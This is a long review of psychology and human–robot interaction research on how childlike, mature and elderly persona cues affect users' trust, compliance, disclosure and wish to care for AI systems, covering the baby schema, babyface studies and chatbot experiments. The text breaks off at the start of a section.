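# How age and vulnerability cues in AI personas affect trust, compliance and protectiveness

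## What age and vulnerability cues are, and how people respond to them in each other

Robots, voice assistants and chatbots usually present a character. Designers choose its face or voice, its name and its way of talking, and users form an impression of the character from these choices, including roughly how old and how strong or frail it seems. Psychologists have studied for decades how apparent age and weakness change the way people treat one another. Few researchers have directly varied the apparent age of a modern chatbot, so most expectations about childlike, mature and elderly machines come from research on human faces, human voices and age stereotypes.

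Suppose a household robot asks its owner to tell it which medicines they take and to leave it switched on tonight so that it can remind them. One version of the robot has a round face, large eyes and a high, lisping voice. Another has plain adult features and a low, even voice. A third has white eyebrows and a slow, slightly cracked voice. All three use the same words and software, and handle the medical data in the same way. The owner has to judge whether the robot means well and whether it knows enough to give reminders about medicines, then decide whether to share the list and whether to leave the power on. Research on how people judge each other gives some reason to think that the robot's face and voice might affect all of these judgments and decisions, even though they shouldn't.

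A persona is the character an AI system presents through its looks, voice, name, description and manner of speaking. An age cue is any feature that makes a persona seem like a child, a mature adult or an old person. Faces and voices are obvious age cues, but a name or a single word in a product description, such as "toddler", can also be one. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, gave 205 Chinese students a story about a railway worker named either Liu Guo or Liu Guoguo. Doubled syllables sound childlike in Chinese names. On a scale from 1 (baby-like) to 7 (adult-like), students rated the person they imagined at 5.61 for the plain name and 4.22 for the doubled name.

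A vulnerability cue is any feature or statement that makes a persona seem weak, needy, afraid or able to be hurt, whatever its apparent age. A robot that pleads in a mature voice for its owner to leave the power on gives a strong vulnerability cue without seeming childlike. A childlike robot that sings, tidies up and asks for nothing gives a strong age cue but hardly any sign of need. In people, the two cues usually occur together because babies are helpless, which makes the research harder to interpret. A finding about baby faces may be about youth, helplessness or simply prettiness. In *Facial appearance and impressions of credibility*, Masip, Garrido and Herrero (2004) tried to separate some of these influences by showing photographs to 324 Spanish undergraduates and treating the babyishness of a face and the age of its owner as different factors.

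Users show deference when they give weight to what a system says or asks. Deference includes trust, advice-taking and compliance, which here means doing what the system asks, not just reporting trust in it. Protectiveness means wanting to care for, help or spare a system, and it includes reluctance to switch the system off. Self-disclosure, which means telling a system personal information, could come from either deference or protectiveness. A person may confide in a listener because its judgement seems good, or because it seems too harmless to do anything with the information.

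### The baby schema

Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, proposed in 1943 that certain infant features trigger a caring response in whoever sees them. He called these features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024), a review in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, translates his list from the German: a large head, a domed forehead that dominates the face, large eyes set below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, a soft and elastic surface, and round protruding cheeks. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. In his account, a doll or an animal with these features could trigger the response as well as a child could, and a real child would seem cute only to the extent that it had them.

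Later researchers kept the facial features from Lorenz's description and mostly dropped the others. A designer who gives a robot a soft casing and a wobbling walk is therefore following Lorenz closely but relying on parts of his idea that few people have tested. Kawaguchi and Waller also note that the small nose and mouth, now standard in descriptions of the baby schema, appear in Lorenz's drawing but not in his written list.

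Lorenz took no measurements, and most later work builds on an experiment by Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), reported in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*. The researchers used photographs of 40 infants aged 7 to 13 months to find the average for each of six facial features and how much it varied. The features were face width and the relative forehead size, eye size, nose length, nose width and mouth size. They then made two altered portraits of each of 17 infants, one with a rounder face, higher forehead, bigger eyes and smaller nose and mouth, and the other with the opposite changes. They kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average so that each picture still looked like a photograph of a real baby. With the unaltered portraits, this made 51 faces.

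Of 122 American undergraduates, one group rated how cute each infant was and another rated how much they would like to take care of it, both on five-point scales, with four seconds per face. After exclusions, mostly for self-reported drug use, 62 people remained in the cuteness task and 44 in the caretaking task. Students rated the high-schema faces cutest and the low-schema faces least cute, and their wish to take care of the infants followed the same order. Women and men agreed about cuteness but differed somewhat on caretaking. Women wanted to take care of the high-schema infants more than the unaltered ones, while men rated those two alike and gave lower ratings only to the low-schema faces.

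Each infant served as its own comparison, with the same hair, skin and expression in all three portraits, so the result must come from the facial proportions and not from one child being prettier than another. It is less certain how far the result extends beyond the rating scale. The researchers had told the students that each infant would appear in several versions, which may have drawn attention to the features under study. The students, aged 19 on average, also reported on a computer how much they wanted to care for each infant, but never had to provide any care. Glocker and colleagues list as limits that they altered only faces and could not manipulate the cheeks.

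Kawaguchi and Waller accept that high-schema faces raise ratings of cuteness and the wish to care, and they describe the method as standard, but they object that researchers use "baby schema" in two senses. Some use it for any infant as opposed to any adult. Others use it for a scale on which an adult can score high and a baby can score low. Lorenz's famous drawing fits the scale better because, apart from the human pair, it compares adult animals with other adults (a robin with a golden oriole, a jerboa with a hare) rather than young animals with their parents. Studies that use one sense do not automatically support claims that use the other. The same ambiguity applies to personas, where "childlike" and "cute" are separate properties, since a chatbot that writes like a six-year-old may not be cute and a cute robot may not strike anyone as a child.

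The review also weakens two claims that popular accounts of cute design tend to assume, that single features trigger the response and that the response is innate. Several studies have found that eye size alone is only weakly related to cuteness, and raters seem to respond to the arrangement of the whole face. The evidence on innateness is mixed. Children aged 3 to 6 already look longer at high-schema faces, but infants of 3.5 and 6 months look longer at adults than at other infants. Studies also disagree widely about when a preference for infants appears. One puts it at 7 to 10 years, another at 13 or 14 for girls and two years later for boys. Nor has anyone shown that the specific facial features have this effect on other primates. The origin of the response may make little difference to an adult who already responds to a cute robot, but it would affect how uniform the response is across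 people. If upbringing and culture shape it, results from American or Chinese students are a poor guide to users elsewhere.

The response extends beyond living things. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn’t It Cute*, enlarged cars' headlights and made other changes to bring the fronts closer to the baby schema, then recorded 57 people's facial muscle activity and ratings. Participants reacted more positively to the altered fronts than to the originals, and did so again on a second viewing. The study is better evidence for pleasant feeling than for protectiveness, because people can like a car front without wanting to look after the car.

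### Babyfaced adults

People judge adults partly by how closely their faces resemble babies' faces. Zebrowitz and Montepare (2008), in *Social Psychological Face Perception*, explain this as overgeneralisation. Failing to respond to a real baby is a more serious mistake than responding a little too gently to an adult who looks like one, so people err on the side of responding. The relevant features are larger eyes, higher eyebrows, a smaller nose bridge, a rounder face, thicker lips, a high forehead and a short chin. Observers take adults with such faces to be naive, submissive, weak, warm and honest.

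Zebrowitz and Montepare describe the same pattern in real decisions. Employers pass over babyfaced people for leadership and mentally demanding work but favour them for jobs that call for congeniality. Courts more often clear babyfaced defendants of intentional crimes but more often find them at fault for negligence. This would make sense if people see babyfaced defendants as honest and not very careful. A babyfaced appearance can therefore count against someone, which discussions of cuteness as an advantage usually leave out.

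There is also some evidence from ordinary behaviour. *Baby talk to the babyfaced* (Zebrowitz, Brownlow and Olson, 1992) found that adults used more baby talk with children whose faces looked especially babyish. Keating, Randall and colleagues (2003) tested whether babyfaced adults attract more help than mature-faced ones in both a western and a non-western culture. According to Glocker and colleagues, adult faces with enlarged eyes and lips did draw more help.

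Evidence is mixed on whether babyfaced people are as warm and gentle as others expect. Zebrowitz and Montepare report that some studies of college students found them warmer and less aggressive than others. But in a larger, more representative sample that researchers followed over many years, babyfaced boys were more quarrelsome and hostile than their mature-faced peers, and did better at school. Babyfaced young men were also more likely to win military awards. In a separate sample of young men at risk of delinquency, the babyfaced ones offended more. One suggested explanation is that boys who are tired of looking soft try to prove they aren't. People grow up with their faces and may adapt to how others react to them, but designers choose a persona's face, so it gives the user no evidence about the honesty of the system or the company that runs it.

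Of the traits in this research, honesty bears most directly on persuasion. *Babyfaces, Trait Inferences, and Company Evaluations in a Public Relations Crisis* (Gorn, Jiang and Johar, 2008) showed Hong Kong students an invented news story in which the head of a company denied having known about a cough medicine's side effects. The researchers had altered his photograph to give him either babyish or mature eyes, eyebrows and chin. When the story said that 1 per cent of users had suffered side effects, students rated the company 3.56 out of 7 if he looked babyfaced and 2.92 if he looked mature, and differences in perceived honesty accounted for most of the gap. When the figure was 20 per cent, his face made no significant difference.

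A further experiment, with 194 students, suggests how the correction happens. Some students had to remember a seven-digit number while they read, and others a single digit. Even when 20 per cent of users had been harmed, those remembering seven digits rated the company higher with a babyfaced chief executive (3.76) than with a mature-faced one (2.96). Those remembering one digit rated the two companies about the same. Gorn and colleagues conclude that people infer honesty from a babyish face spontaneously and withdraw the inference only when they have both a strong reason and the attention to spare. In another of their experiments, where the story made watchfulness the most important quality in a chief executive, the effect reversed and innocence became a liability.

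In the pilot study, the babyish features in the photograph changed students' ratings of the man's kindness, honesty and warmth, but not of his age or expertise. Baby-schema features can therefore affect trust in a persona that no user would describe as a child, and a rule or study based only on apparent age would miss them.

Gorn and colleagues describe Brownlow's 1992 work as the only earlier study to connect babyfaceness, trustworthiness and persuasion. In their summary, Brownlow found that a babyfaced speaker won more agreement than a mature-faced one when the audience considered the speaker untrustworthy. Brownlow did not study machines, but if the finding applies to them, a childlike persona would help a company most when users have grounds to doubt the company's honesty. The finding gives no reason to expect a childlike persona to persuade when users' doubts are about knowledge rather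 than honesty.

The evidence that babyfaced people seem less competent is weaker than the evidence that they seem warmer. Zebrowitz and Montepare describe many studies in which people judged babyish faces to be intellectually weaker. But when Zhang and Liu showed 307 Chinese students a babyfaced or a mature-faced man, the students rated the babyfaced one warmer (4.75 against 4.33 on a seven-point scale) and no less competent. They also rated him more trustworthy, as expected, but that difference fell just short of significance. In a further experiment, in which 346 students rated still pictures of AI avatars, the cute avatar seemed warmer and the two avatars did not differ reliably in competence. Each experiment compared only two faces, so they cannot overturn the older literature, but they suggest that a designer could make a persona look softer without making it look less competent.

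Zhang and Liu's main question was how likely students thought the man in the picture was to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five. Students put the chance at about 55 per cent for the babyfaced man and 68 per cent for the other. Perceived warmth did not explain the difference. Zhang and Liu suggest, but did not test, that people may expect a babyfaced person to be passive. This would fit the older finding that babyfaced adults seem submissive, and instructions from a speaker who seems submissive don't carry much force.

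### Old age, warmth and competence

The terms warmth and competence come from the stereotype content model, a general account of how people judge others that Susan Fiske and colleagues set out in 2002. Warmth is how well-meaning someone seems, and competence is how capable they seem. In this model, people see many social groups as high on one and low on the other, and how they feel about a group depends on where they place it. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008) connect pity with groups seen as warm but incompetent, and envy with groups seen as competent but cold.

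Old people are the standard example of a pitied group. *This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005) reports that Americans see them as warm because they do not compete with anyone, and as incompetent because they have low status. The same stereotype appeared in data from six other countries, three of them with collectivist cultures. *A Social Psychological Perspective on the Stigmatization of Older Adults*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, gives the example of the "perfect grandmother", whom people see as warm and likeable but not very mentally capable.

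The two halves of the stereotype, warmth and incompetence, may even reinforce each other. Cuddy and colleagues had 55 college students rate an elderly person whose description suggested high incompetence, low incompetence or neither. The students gave the high-incompetence version a warmth score of 7.47, the low-incompetence version 6.85 and the control version 6.59, according to Cuddy, Norton and Fiske's 2016 corrigendum, which replaced numbers in the original article. Incompetence made the person seem warmer, but competence did not make the person seem colder than the control. With fewer than twenty students per version, this is weak evidence for design, but it suggests that a few stumbles and forgotten words might make an elderly persona more likeable and less authoritative, and that a capable elderly persona need not seem cold.

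Other evidence does not fit the grandmother stereotype. Zebrowitz and Montepare report that people often judge older faces to be less healthy, competent, powerful, sociable and warm than younger ones. They attribute this partly to older faces resembling faces with signs of illness, which people react badly to. People may judge older voices differently. *Doddery but dear* (2020), the Centre for Ageing Better's review of attitudes to later life, cites research in which listeners heard older voices as "less powerful but wiser".

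The findings probably disagree because participants were responding to different things. People asked about stereotypes think of a social group, and "old people" brings grandparents to mind. People shown a photograph see a particular face with its lines and shadows, while people who hear a voice can detect age without seeing a face. If this reading is right, making a persona old has no single effect. An assistant described as a "retired schoolteacher", a robot with a wrinkled face and a speaker with an aged voice would need to be tested separately. The aged voice might make a persona seem wiser, while the wrinkled face might make it seem less warm.

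The stereotype also poorly predicts whether people will care for someone old. Pity can lead people to help, but the Centre for Ageing Better, drawing on the same line of research, also links pity for old people to neglect and exclusion. People may feel tenderly towards an old person and still not phone them, whereas Lorenz proposed that tenderness towards infants moves people to act.

### Agency and experience

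Warmth and competence describe how someone is likely to behave towards others. Other research examines what kind of mind people think someone or something has. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used online surveys in which participants compared the mental capacities of characters including a frog, a chimpanzee, a human fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot. More than 2,000 people took part, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007).

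The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together. They found two groups. They named the first experience, the capacity to feel, and it included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. The second was agency, the capacity to plan and act, and it included self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. Both were associated with how much people valued a mind, but they were linked to different moral judgements. Bower reports in *Two dimensions of mind perception* that participants thought characters high in agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, and that the characters they most wanted to spare from harm were high in experience, such as the little girl.

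A robot and a baby sit near opposite corners of this scheme. People may credit a robot with complex goals but hardly with pain or fear, while they readily credit a baby with sensations but recognise that it can form few intentions (Theriault and Young, 2014). A childlike persona combines the two. If the age cue works, it should move the machine towards the baby's corner, and a vulnerability cue such as "that hurts" should do so more directly, because it explicitly claims experience. Users should then be more reluctant to switch the system off. The scheme also suggests that users would hold a mature persona more responsible for its mistakes. Gray and colleagues did not vary the apparent age of their robot, so these predictions are inferred from where the characters fell in the scheme.

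Experience and warmth are separate judgements. A calm, nurse-like voice can seem very warm without seeming able to suffer, and a frightened, sulky character can seem able to suffer without seeming warm. Vulnerability cues mainly affect judgements of experience. Age cues affect all of these judgements at once, which is one reason childlike personas are hard to study cleanly.

Not all psychologists accept that people divide minds into just two parts, agency and experience. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) consider this conclusion premature. They suggest that the two parts may capture how people tell different kinds of being apart, but not how people think about mental life as a whole. This narrower reading is nearly enough for predicting reactions to machines, since a user who meets a robot has to work out what kind of being it is. However,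 it means that a high "experience" score does not prove that users believe a chatbot has an inner life like their own.

### Why people apply such judgements to machines

The research on babies, faces and old people is relevant to AI personas because there is evidence that users don't keep machines in a separate mental category. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and colleagues began collecting this evidence in the early 1990s. Their thesis, "computers are social actors", is that people follow the same rules with computers as with each other. For example, they write in a paper on computers as teammates that people observe norms of politeness even when a computer asks them for an evaluation. To test the thesis, they took a known finding from social psychology, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held.

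Nass and Moon, in a review for the *Journal of Social Issues*, add experiments on reciprocity and on the "personality" of computers, and one in which viewers judged the content better on a television set labelled as a specialist than on a generalist set. They attribute such results to habit, arguing that people are so practised in social behaviour that a few cues trigger it before they consider whether it is appropriate. On this account, users need not believe that the machine is a person, and Nass and Moon explicitly say that anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things, cannot explain their findings.

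Later theorists have tended to keep both routes, one in which people respond without thinking and one in which they knowingly treat a thing as partly human. *The 'Aww' Factor* (Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In its survey of robots, cuter machines drew a stronger wish to care, and a rater's own tendency to anthropomorphise influenced the response. Reminding users that "this is only a program" might help curb the response if belief plays a part, but should do little if it is habit alone, since they already knew that.

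Another weakness in extending these findings from people to machines is that experiments do not always check whether participants see the machine as acting by itself. Zhang and Liu told participants that the cute avatar stood for an AI system, but did not verify that participants thought of it that way. They concede that the answers may reflect impressions of a human being. The early computer studies also used machines that could barely hold a conversation. Modern chatbots give far more social cues, which ought to strengthen the reaction, but people now use them daily and may have grown used to them, which could weaken it. The older studies cannot show which effect is larger.

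### What the theories predict for three personas

Researchers can test predictions about personas in three main ways. In rating studies, people give their impressions of existing faces, voices or robots, which can reveal correlations but not causes. In experiments, researchers change one cue and randomly assign participants to versions, so they can measure the cue's effect, but the experiments often last only a few minutes and end with a questionnaire. Researchers can also observe how people actually use products over months, though they can't tell which feature caused the behavior.

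The predictions are least certain for compliance, because it depends on what the persona asks for. The robot with the medicine list asked for the list and asked to be left switched on. Handing over the list makes sense only if the robot can use it competently, so the mature persona should have the advantage. Leaving the power on can look like a favour to the robot, and for that request the childlike persona should have the advantage, going by the babyface research and the work on experience. An experiment that measured only favours would therefore give the opposite result from one that measured only advice about which persona gets more compliance. Compliance with an elderly persona depends on whether users take its age as a sign of wisdom or of decline.

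None of these theories is about disclosure, so the predictions for it are the most speculative. A childlike listener seems honest and harmless, so it should be easier to confide in. But adults simplify their speech for babyish children, and few people discuss their divorce or debts with a child. A mature persona should encourage more disclosure when the user wants help solving a problem.

The predictions below assume that the user is an adult, that each persona uses the same words, and that no vulnerability cue is added. A plea or a show of fear should make users care more about any of the three personas, and would probably reduce the mature persona's authority somewhat.

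| Outcome | Childlike persona | Mature persona | Elderly persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in honesty | Higher, until strong contrary evidence meets an attentive user | Lower than for the childlike persona | Theories disagree: higher from the stereotype of warmth, lower from ratings of old faces |
| Trust in competence | Lower in most babyface research; Zhang and Liu found no drop | Highest | Theories disagree: lower from the stereotype, but older voices can seem wiser |
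| Compliance | Lower for advice, higher for requests for help | Higher for advice, lower for requests for help | Theories disagree: depends on whether users hear wisdom or decline |
| Disclosure | Theories disagree: a harmless listener, but one to whom adults talk down | Higher where the user wants expert help | Higher if the persona seems warm; little direct basis |
| Care | Highest | Lowest | Theories disagree: pity may bring help or neglect |

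## Ratings of robot and avatar faces

If infant features make people want to look after a machine, people seeing robots for the first time should want to care more for the cuter ones. Perugia and colleagues tested this with photographs of 251 robots from the ABOT database, a collection of robots with at least some human features. Each participant rated one of five groups of 50 or 51 photographs.

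Two separate groups rated the robots online. In the first survey, 156 people rated how cute each robot was, from 1 (not cute at all) to 7 (extremely cute), and how strongly it made them feel each of nine emotions. In the second, 152 people rated how much they would like to take care of each robot and how likely they would be to help and protect it. Answers to these three questions agreed so closely that the researchers averaged them into one caretaking score. Using two groups kept the questionnaires short and made their purpose harder to guess. However, nobody rated both cuteness and caretaking, so the figures linking the two compare one group's averages with the other's.

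Robots with higher average cuteness ratings also had higher average caretaking scores (r = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Robots that looked older, according to an earlier set of ratings of the same robots, were rated less cute (r = -0.64). Perceived age was much more strongly correlated with cuteness than any other feature the researchers checked. Robots with faces were rated slightly cuter (r = 0.24), while human likeness and perceived gender had no reliable correlation with cuteness.

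A correlation of -0.64 means that perceived age accounts for about 41 per cent of the differences in cuteness. Perugia and colleagues do not report the correlation between perceived age and the wish to care, the most relevant figure for age cues. That correlation would be about -0.49 if looking young affected the wish to care only by making a robot cuter, but the two published correlations allow any value from almost zero to -0.98. The team has released its average ratings as the Aww-ROBO dataset, so anyone who also has the age ratings could calculate it.

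### How much of the link runs through emotion

The researchers then asked whether cute robots attract care because they make people feel good. A mediation analysis divides the link between two things into a part that passes through a third thing and a part that does not. Here there were two possible routes:

- **Positive emotion.** A robot one point cuter scored 0.56 higher on feelings such as delight and sympathy, and each extra point of those feelings went with 0.49 more caretaking. Multiplying the two gives 0.27.
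- **Negative emotion.** A robot one point cuter scored 0.43 lower on feelings such as distress and irritation, and each point less of those feelings went with 0.32 more caretaking. That gives 0.14.

A direct link of 0.21 remained after the researchers accounted for both routes, which brings the total to 0.62. In other words, a robot that seemed one point cuter scored about 0.6 points higher on caretaking, and roughly two thirds of that ran through emotion. (These must be points on the rating scales, because in standardised units the total would equal the correlation of 0.77.)

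The total association is better supported than its division into direct and indirect links. Cuteness and positive emotion correlated at 0.94, and the same people rated both within minutes, so they may have been reporting a single reaction twice. The direct link has a standard error of 0.09, so its plausible range is about 0.03 to 0.39. The model would fit equally well with some of its arrows reversed, for instance if positive emotion made a robot look cute. Perugia and colleagues call for experiments that vary cuteness to settle the causal question.

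### Averages and individual users

These correlations describe averages across robots and raters, and individual raters agreed poorly with one another. The researchers measured agreement on cuteness with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the robots rather than the raters. It was 0.225 for one person's rating and 0.899 for the average of a whole group.

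Both figures come from the same data. Each group had about 31 raters, and the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives 31 × 0.225 / (1 + 30 × 0.225) = 0.90. One rater may dislike orange plastic, another may give every robot a high mark, and a third may be tired by the fortieth robot. Averaging across 31 people largely cancels out these differences, so the average mostly reflects the robot's appeal to the group.

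Differences between raters don't cancel out for a single user. A robot's underlying group appeal would correlate with one person's cuteness rating at only about 0.47 (the square root of 0.225) and explain less than a quarter of the variation in that person's ratings. The researchers report no agreement figures for caretaking, on which individuals might differ more or less than on cuteness. The averages are therefore much more useful to a manufacturer choosing a face for many robots than to a family wondering whether a grandfather will grow protective of his care robot.

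### Who responds most

People's tendency to anthropomorphise predicted some of the differences in their responses to the robots. Perugia and colleagues measured this tendency by asking participants how far the average robot has consciousness, the average computer has a mind of its own and technology has intentions. Those who gave higher answers found the robots cuter and wanted more to care for them, but also reported more negative emotions. Seeing a mind in a machine therefore seems to make it more disturbing as well as more appealing.

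Participants with more empathic concern, the tendency to feel for others in trouble, also had a stronger wish to care for the robots, and their pleasant feelings were slightly more closely linked to cuteness. Older participants wanted to care for the robots more than younger ones did and reported fewer negative emotions. But participants in the caretaking survey were 33.5 years old on average, so it provides little evidence about people in their seventies or eighties, to whom companies often market companion robots.

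Women and men did not differ in their wish to take care of the robots, whereas Glocker and colleagues had found some difference with infant faces. Perugia and colleagues suggest that this is because pictures of robots matter less than pictures of infants for the survival of offspring. A simpler explanation may be that their analysis held empathic concern constant, and women scored higher on it (5.78 against 4.87 out of 7). Women also rated the robots as cuter than men did, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for empathic concern. The caretaking result therefore applies to women and men with similar levels of empathy, and not necessarily to women and men in general.

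### Changing the face

The 251 robots differed in many ways besides their infant features. Other researchers have isolated the effect of the face by changing it while keeping the rest of the robot the same. Most measured trust rather than the wish to care for the robot.

Rounder eyes are the feature most consistently linked to higher trust. Song and Luximon (2024), in *When Trustworthiness Meets Face*, showed each of 211 people one of six versions of a robot. Those who saw round eyes rated its trustworthiness at 6.02 out of 9, compared with 5.51 for narrow eyes, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, seated 32 people in front of a Furhat, a physical robot with a face projected onto a mask. Trust ratings averaged about 4.3 out of 7 for its round-eyed faces and about 3.7 for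 its narrow-eyed faces.

Larger eyes are also part of the baby schema, but the evidence for their effect is weaker. *The effect of facial features on facial anthropomorphic trustworthiness in social robots* (Song, Luximon and Luximon, 2021) found with 270 participants that large eyes raised trustworthiness. Barrow and Moore found no overall effect of eye size, and among their round-eyed faces, those with smaller eyes were rated better. Participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance", and the researchers acknowledge that they may have enlarged them too much.

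Eye size made no significant difference among older adults either. In *The Trusted Caregiver*, Hu (2024) asked 162 people with an average age of 69 to rate virtual agents with the face of a girl aged about four to six. Hu varied six features of the eyes and mouth in three steps each, which produced 729 faces, and each person saw nine. Faces with the smallest mouth scored 5.49 out of 7 for credibility, against about 5.0 for the two larger sizes, which fits the baby schema. Participants also preferred widely spaced eyes, which does not fit it, since by Hu's account infants' eyes sit closer together than adults'.

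Hu's results are hard to apply to design, partly because the abstract and the later results give different eye spacings for the most credible face. Every agent was a child, so the experiment cannot show whether older people would trust a childlike agent more than an adult one. The questions referred to the agent as "the girl" to keep the wording simple, so some participants may have judged the honesty of a pictured child rather than that of a computer system.

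A robot's facial expression can affect trust more than its apparent age does. In the 2024 experiment by Song and Luximon, robots with an upturned or neutral mouth scored about 6.2 for trustworthiness, and those with a downturned mouth scored 5.0. That gap is more than twice the one for eye shape, and a sad mouth does not make a robot look older. If people trust a robot with round eyes and a smile, the reason may be the smile rather than the "babyface".

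Findings about human faces do not always apply to robots. People tend to trust humans with wide faces less, but in an experiment with 240 people, Song and Luximon (2021), in *The Face of Trust*, found that people trusted robots with wide faces more. Participants gave the widest faces an average trust rating of about 6.2 out of 9 and the narrowest about 5.4. The researchers had predicted this because people like to own things that look dominant. Infants also have wide faces, so the baby schema could also explain the result, but making the head round instead of rectangular had no significant effect, which is some evidence against that explanation.

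Infant features can also be overdone. In an experiment summarised by Perugia and colleagues, Chen and Jia (2023) altered the faces of five existing robots and found that stronger infant features generally made them seem cuter and more trustworthy than weaker ones. The exception was Flobi, whose designers had already modelled its face on a little girl's. Strengthening its infant features further made it seem less cute and less trustworthy. Chen and Jia suspect that exaggerated features suit abstract robots but make very humanlike or animal-like ones unsettling, as almost-human figures can be. In their 2020 review, *Trust in AI Agent*, Song and Luximon similarly warn that combining the best eyes, mouth and head from separate experiments may produce a "Frankenstein-like" face.

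### What the trust questionnaires measured

All of these researchers wrote about trust, but they asked about different things.

| Study | Measure | Kind of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Song and Luximon (2024) | Five ratings: credible, sincere, honest, believable, convincing | Honesty and believability |
| Hu | Five ratings: reliable, sincere, honest, trustworthy, persuasive | Mainly honesty |
| Barrow and Moore | Five statements on deception, suspicion, integrity, trust and reliability, plus a game with tokens | Expected honesty, and willingness to take a small risk |
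| Song and Luximon (2021) | Seventeen ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity | Competence as well as good intentions |
| Chen and Jia | One rating from untrustworthy to trustworthy | Whatever the participant understood by the word |

Most of the support for babyish eyes and mouths therefore concerns honesty. This agrees with the research on babyfaced adults, but it leaves open whether people would think a round-eyed robot knows enough to advise them about medicines. Broader definitions of trustworthiness may not settle this either. *Initial Trust in AI Agent* (Song, 2021), a doctoral thesis, divides the trustworthiness of a robot's face into capability, ethical concern, human likeness and positive feeling, so a robot could be rated more trustworthy because it is pleasant to look at.

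Only Barrow and Moore added a measure of behaviour. Participants decided how many tokens to give the robot, knowing that the tokens would multiply and that the robot could keep them all. They gave more tokens to robots with round-eyed faces. The stakes were low, since participants received only a chance at one of two £25 vouchers for taking part, and they never learned what the robot gave back.

In *Cross-cultural Design and Evaluation of Robot Prototypes based on Kawaii (Cute) Attributes*, Berque, Chiba and colleagues showed 81 American and Japanese students short videos of eight pairs of virtual robots. The robots in each pair did the same job, such as cleaning floors or selling drinks, and differed in one feature. Students generally found the rounder, shorter, smaller or more animal-like robot cuter, but not more trustworthy, and usually preferred to be around it. Cuteness ratings did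 not differ significantly between the two countries or between women and men.

*Cross-cultural Affective Evaluation of Kawaii Robots in Virtual Spaces* (Laohakangvalvit, Sripian and colleagues) later analysed the other answers for six of the pairs. When students compared a round drinks machine with a square one, 43 found the round one more approachable and 9 the square one. On trustworthiness the split was 18 to 17, and the other 46 saw no difference. Trust results for the remaining pairs were similar or inconclusive.

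Both teams suggest that a short video gives people too little information to judge trustworthiness. The type of change may also matter, since most of these pairs differed in body shape or size, whereas the experiments that raised trust changed the eyes or mouth. In the only pair where the cuter robot had a face (an elephant's) and the other had none, 31 students trusted the robot with the face more and 18 trusted the other more, a difference too small to be conclusive. A cute body may make a robot pleasant to be around without affecting how honest it seems.

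### From first impressions to use

The participants in these studies judged pictures or videos, except for Barrow and Moore's 32, who were not allowed to talk to the robot. A photograph doesn't convey a robot's size or voice, which could strengthen or spoil the impression its face makes. Perugia and colleagues also note that the robots in their photographs held different poses, which can affect how cute they look.

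Like the scores for infant faces, the caretaking scores measure only stated intentions. No one in these surveys had to decide whether to switch a robot off, so experiments that observe people handling robots are better evidence of protectiveness.

A robot's initial appeal may not last or extend to every task. Perugia and colleagues review research by Guo and colleagues in which cuteness made customers more willing to deal with a service robot for entertainment or friendly conversation, but not for financial advice or car repairs. Maeiro and colleagues found that cuteness affected people's initial interest in a service robot, while long-term acceptance depended on how useful they thought it was. Jibo and Kuri, two charming home robots, both failed commercially.

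## Experiments on trust, advice and compliance

A photograph can't show whether people still trust a persona once it starts giving advice or asking for things. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) studied people who had just used a text-based travel chatbot. Everyone used the same chatbot, but most participants first read that its makers had modelled it on one of four characters: a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". A fifth group read no description.

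The researchers chose these four descriptions from a longer list that online workers had rated for warmth and competence. The workers rated the toddler and the professional as warm, and the teenager and the executive as cold. They rated both young people low on competence and both working adults high, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apparent age from that of apparent skill.

In this Wizard-of-Oz study, five customer-support professionals secretly typed the replies of the travel agent, which participants believed was automated. The professionals did not know which description each participant had read. They kept their answers emotionally neutral and worked from a fixed list of hotels and flights. If a question went beyond the list, they replied that they did not have the information. Each participant compared trips from Montreal to New York, Berlin and Paris, then chose a hotel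 and two flights. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected a human, leaving 140 participants.

Before the chat, people who had read a low-competence description expected the agent to be harder to use than those who had read a high-competence one (ease-of-use scores of 2.41 and 3.10 out of 5). After the chat, they rated it easier to use than the high-competence groups did (4.02 against 3.58). They were also more willing to keep using the agent (4.25 against 3.42) and to cooperate with it (4.39 against 3.69). Warm descriptions increased willingness to cooperate with the agent, but not to keep using it.

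A second experiment, with 120 new participants, compared five descriptions of the agent, as a "toddler", "middle schooler", "young student", "recent graduate" or "trained professional". Participants reported a stronger intention to adopt the agent when it was described as a toddler than as a trained professional (4.42 against 3.35), and a stronger desire to cooperate with it (4.50 against 3.87). Only about 20 people read each description, so these figures are imprecise. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true gap in intention to adopt could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8 points.

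The results do not show a general advantage for childlike personas. The toddler's advantage did not extend to the "middle schooler", which had the lowest cooperation score of the five descriptions (3.52), though the four descriptions other than the toddler did not differ reliably from one another.

In a third experiment, 80 people read one of the original four descriptions without using the agent. Their interest in trying it was 3.35 for the professional, 2.55 for the executive, 1.63 for the toddler and 1.38 for the teenager. A company that advertised its assistant as a toddler might therefore attract few users, even if those users liked it. Khadpe and colleagues suggest advertising the agent as a professional and then having it introduce itself as a trainee.

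### Why low expectations helped

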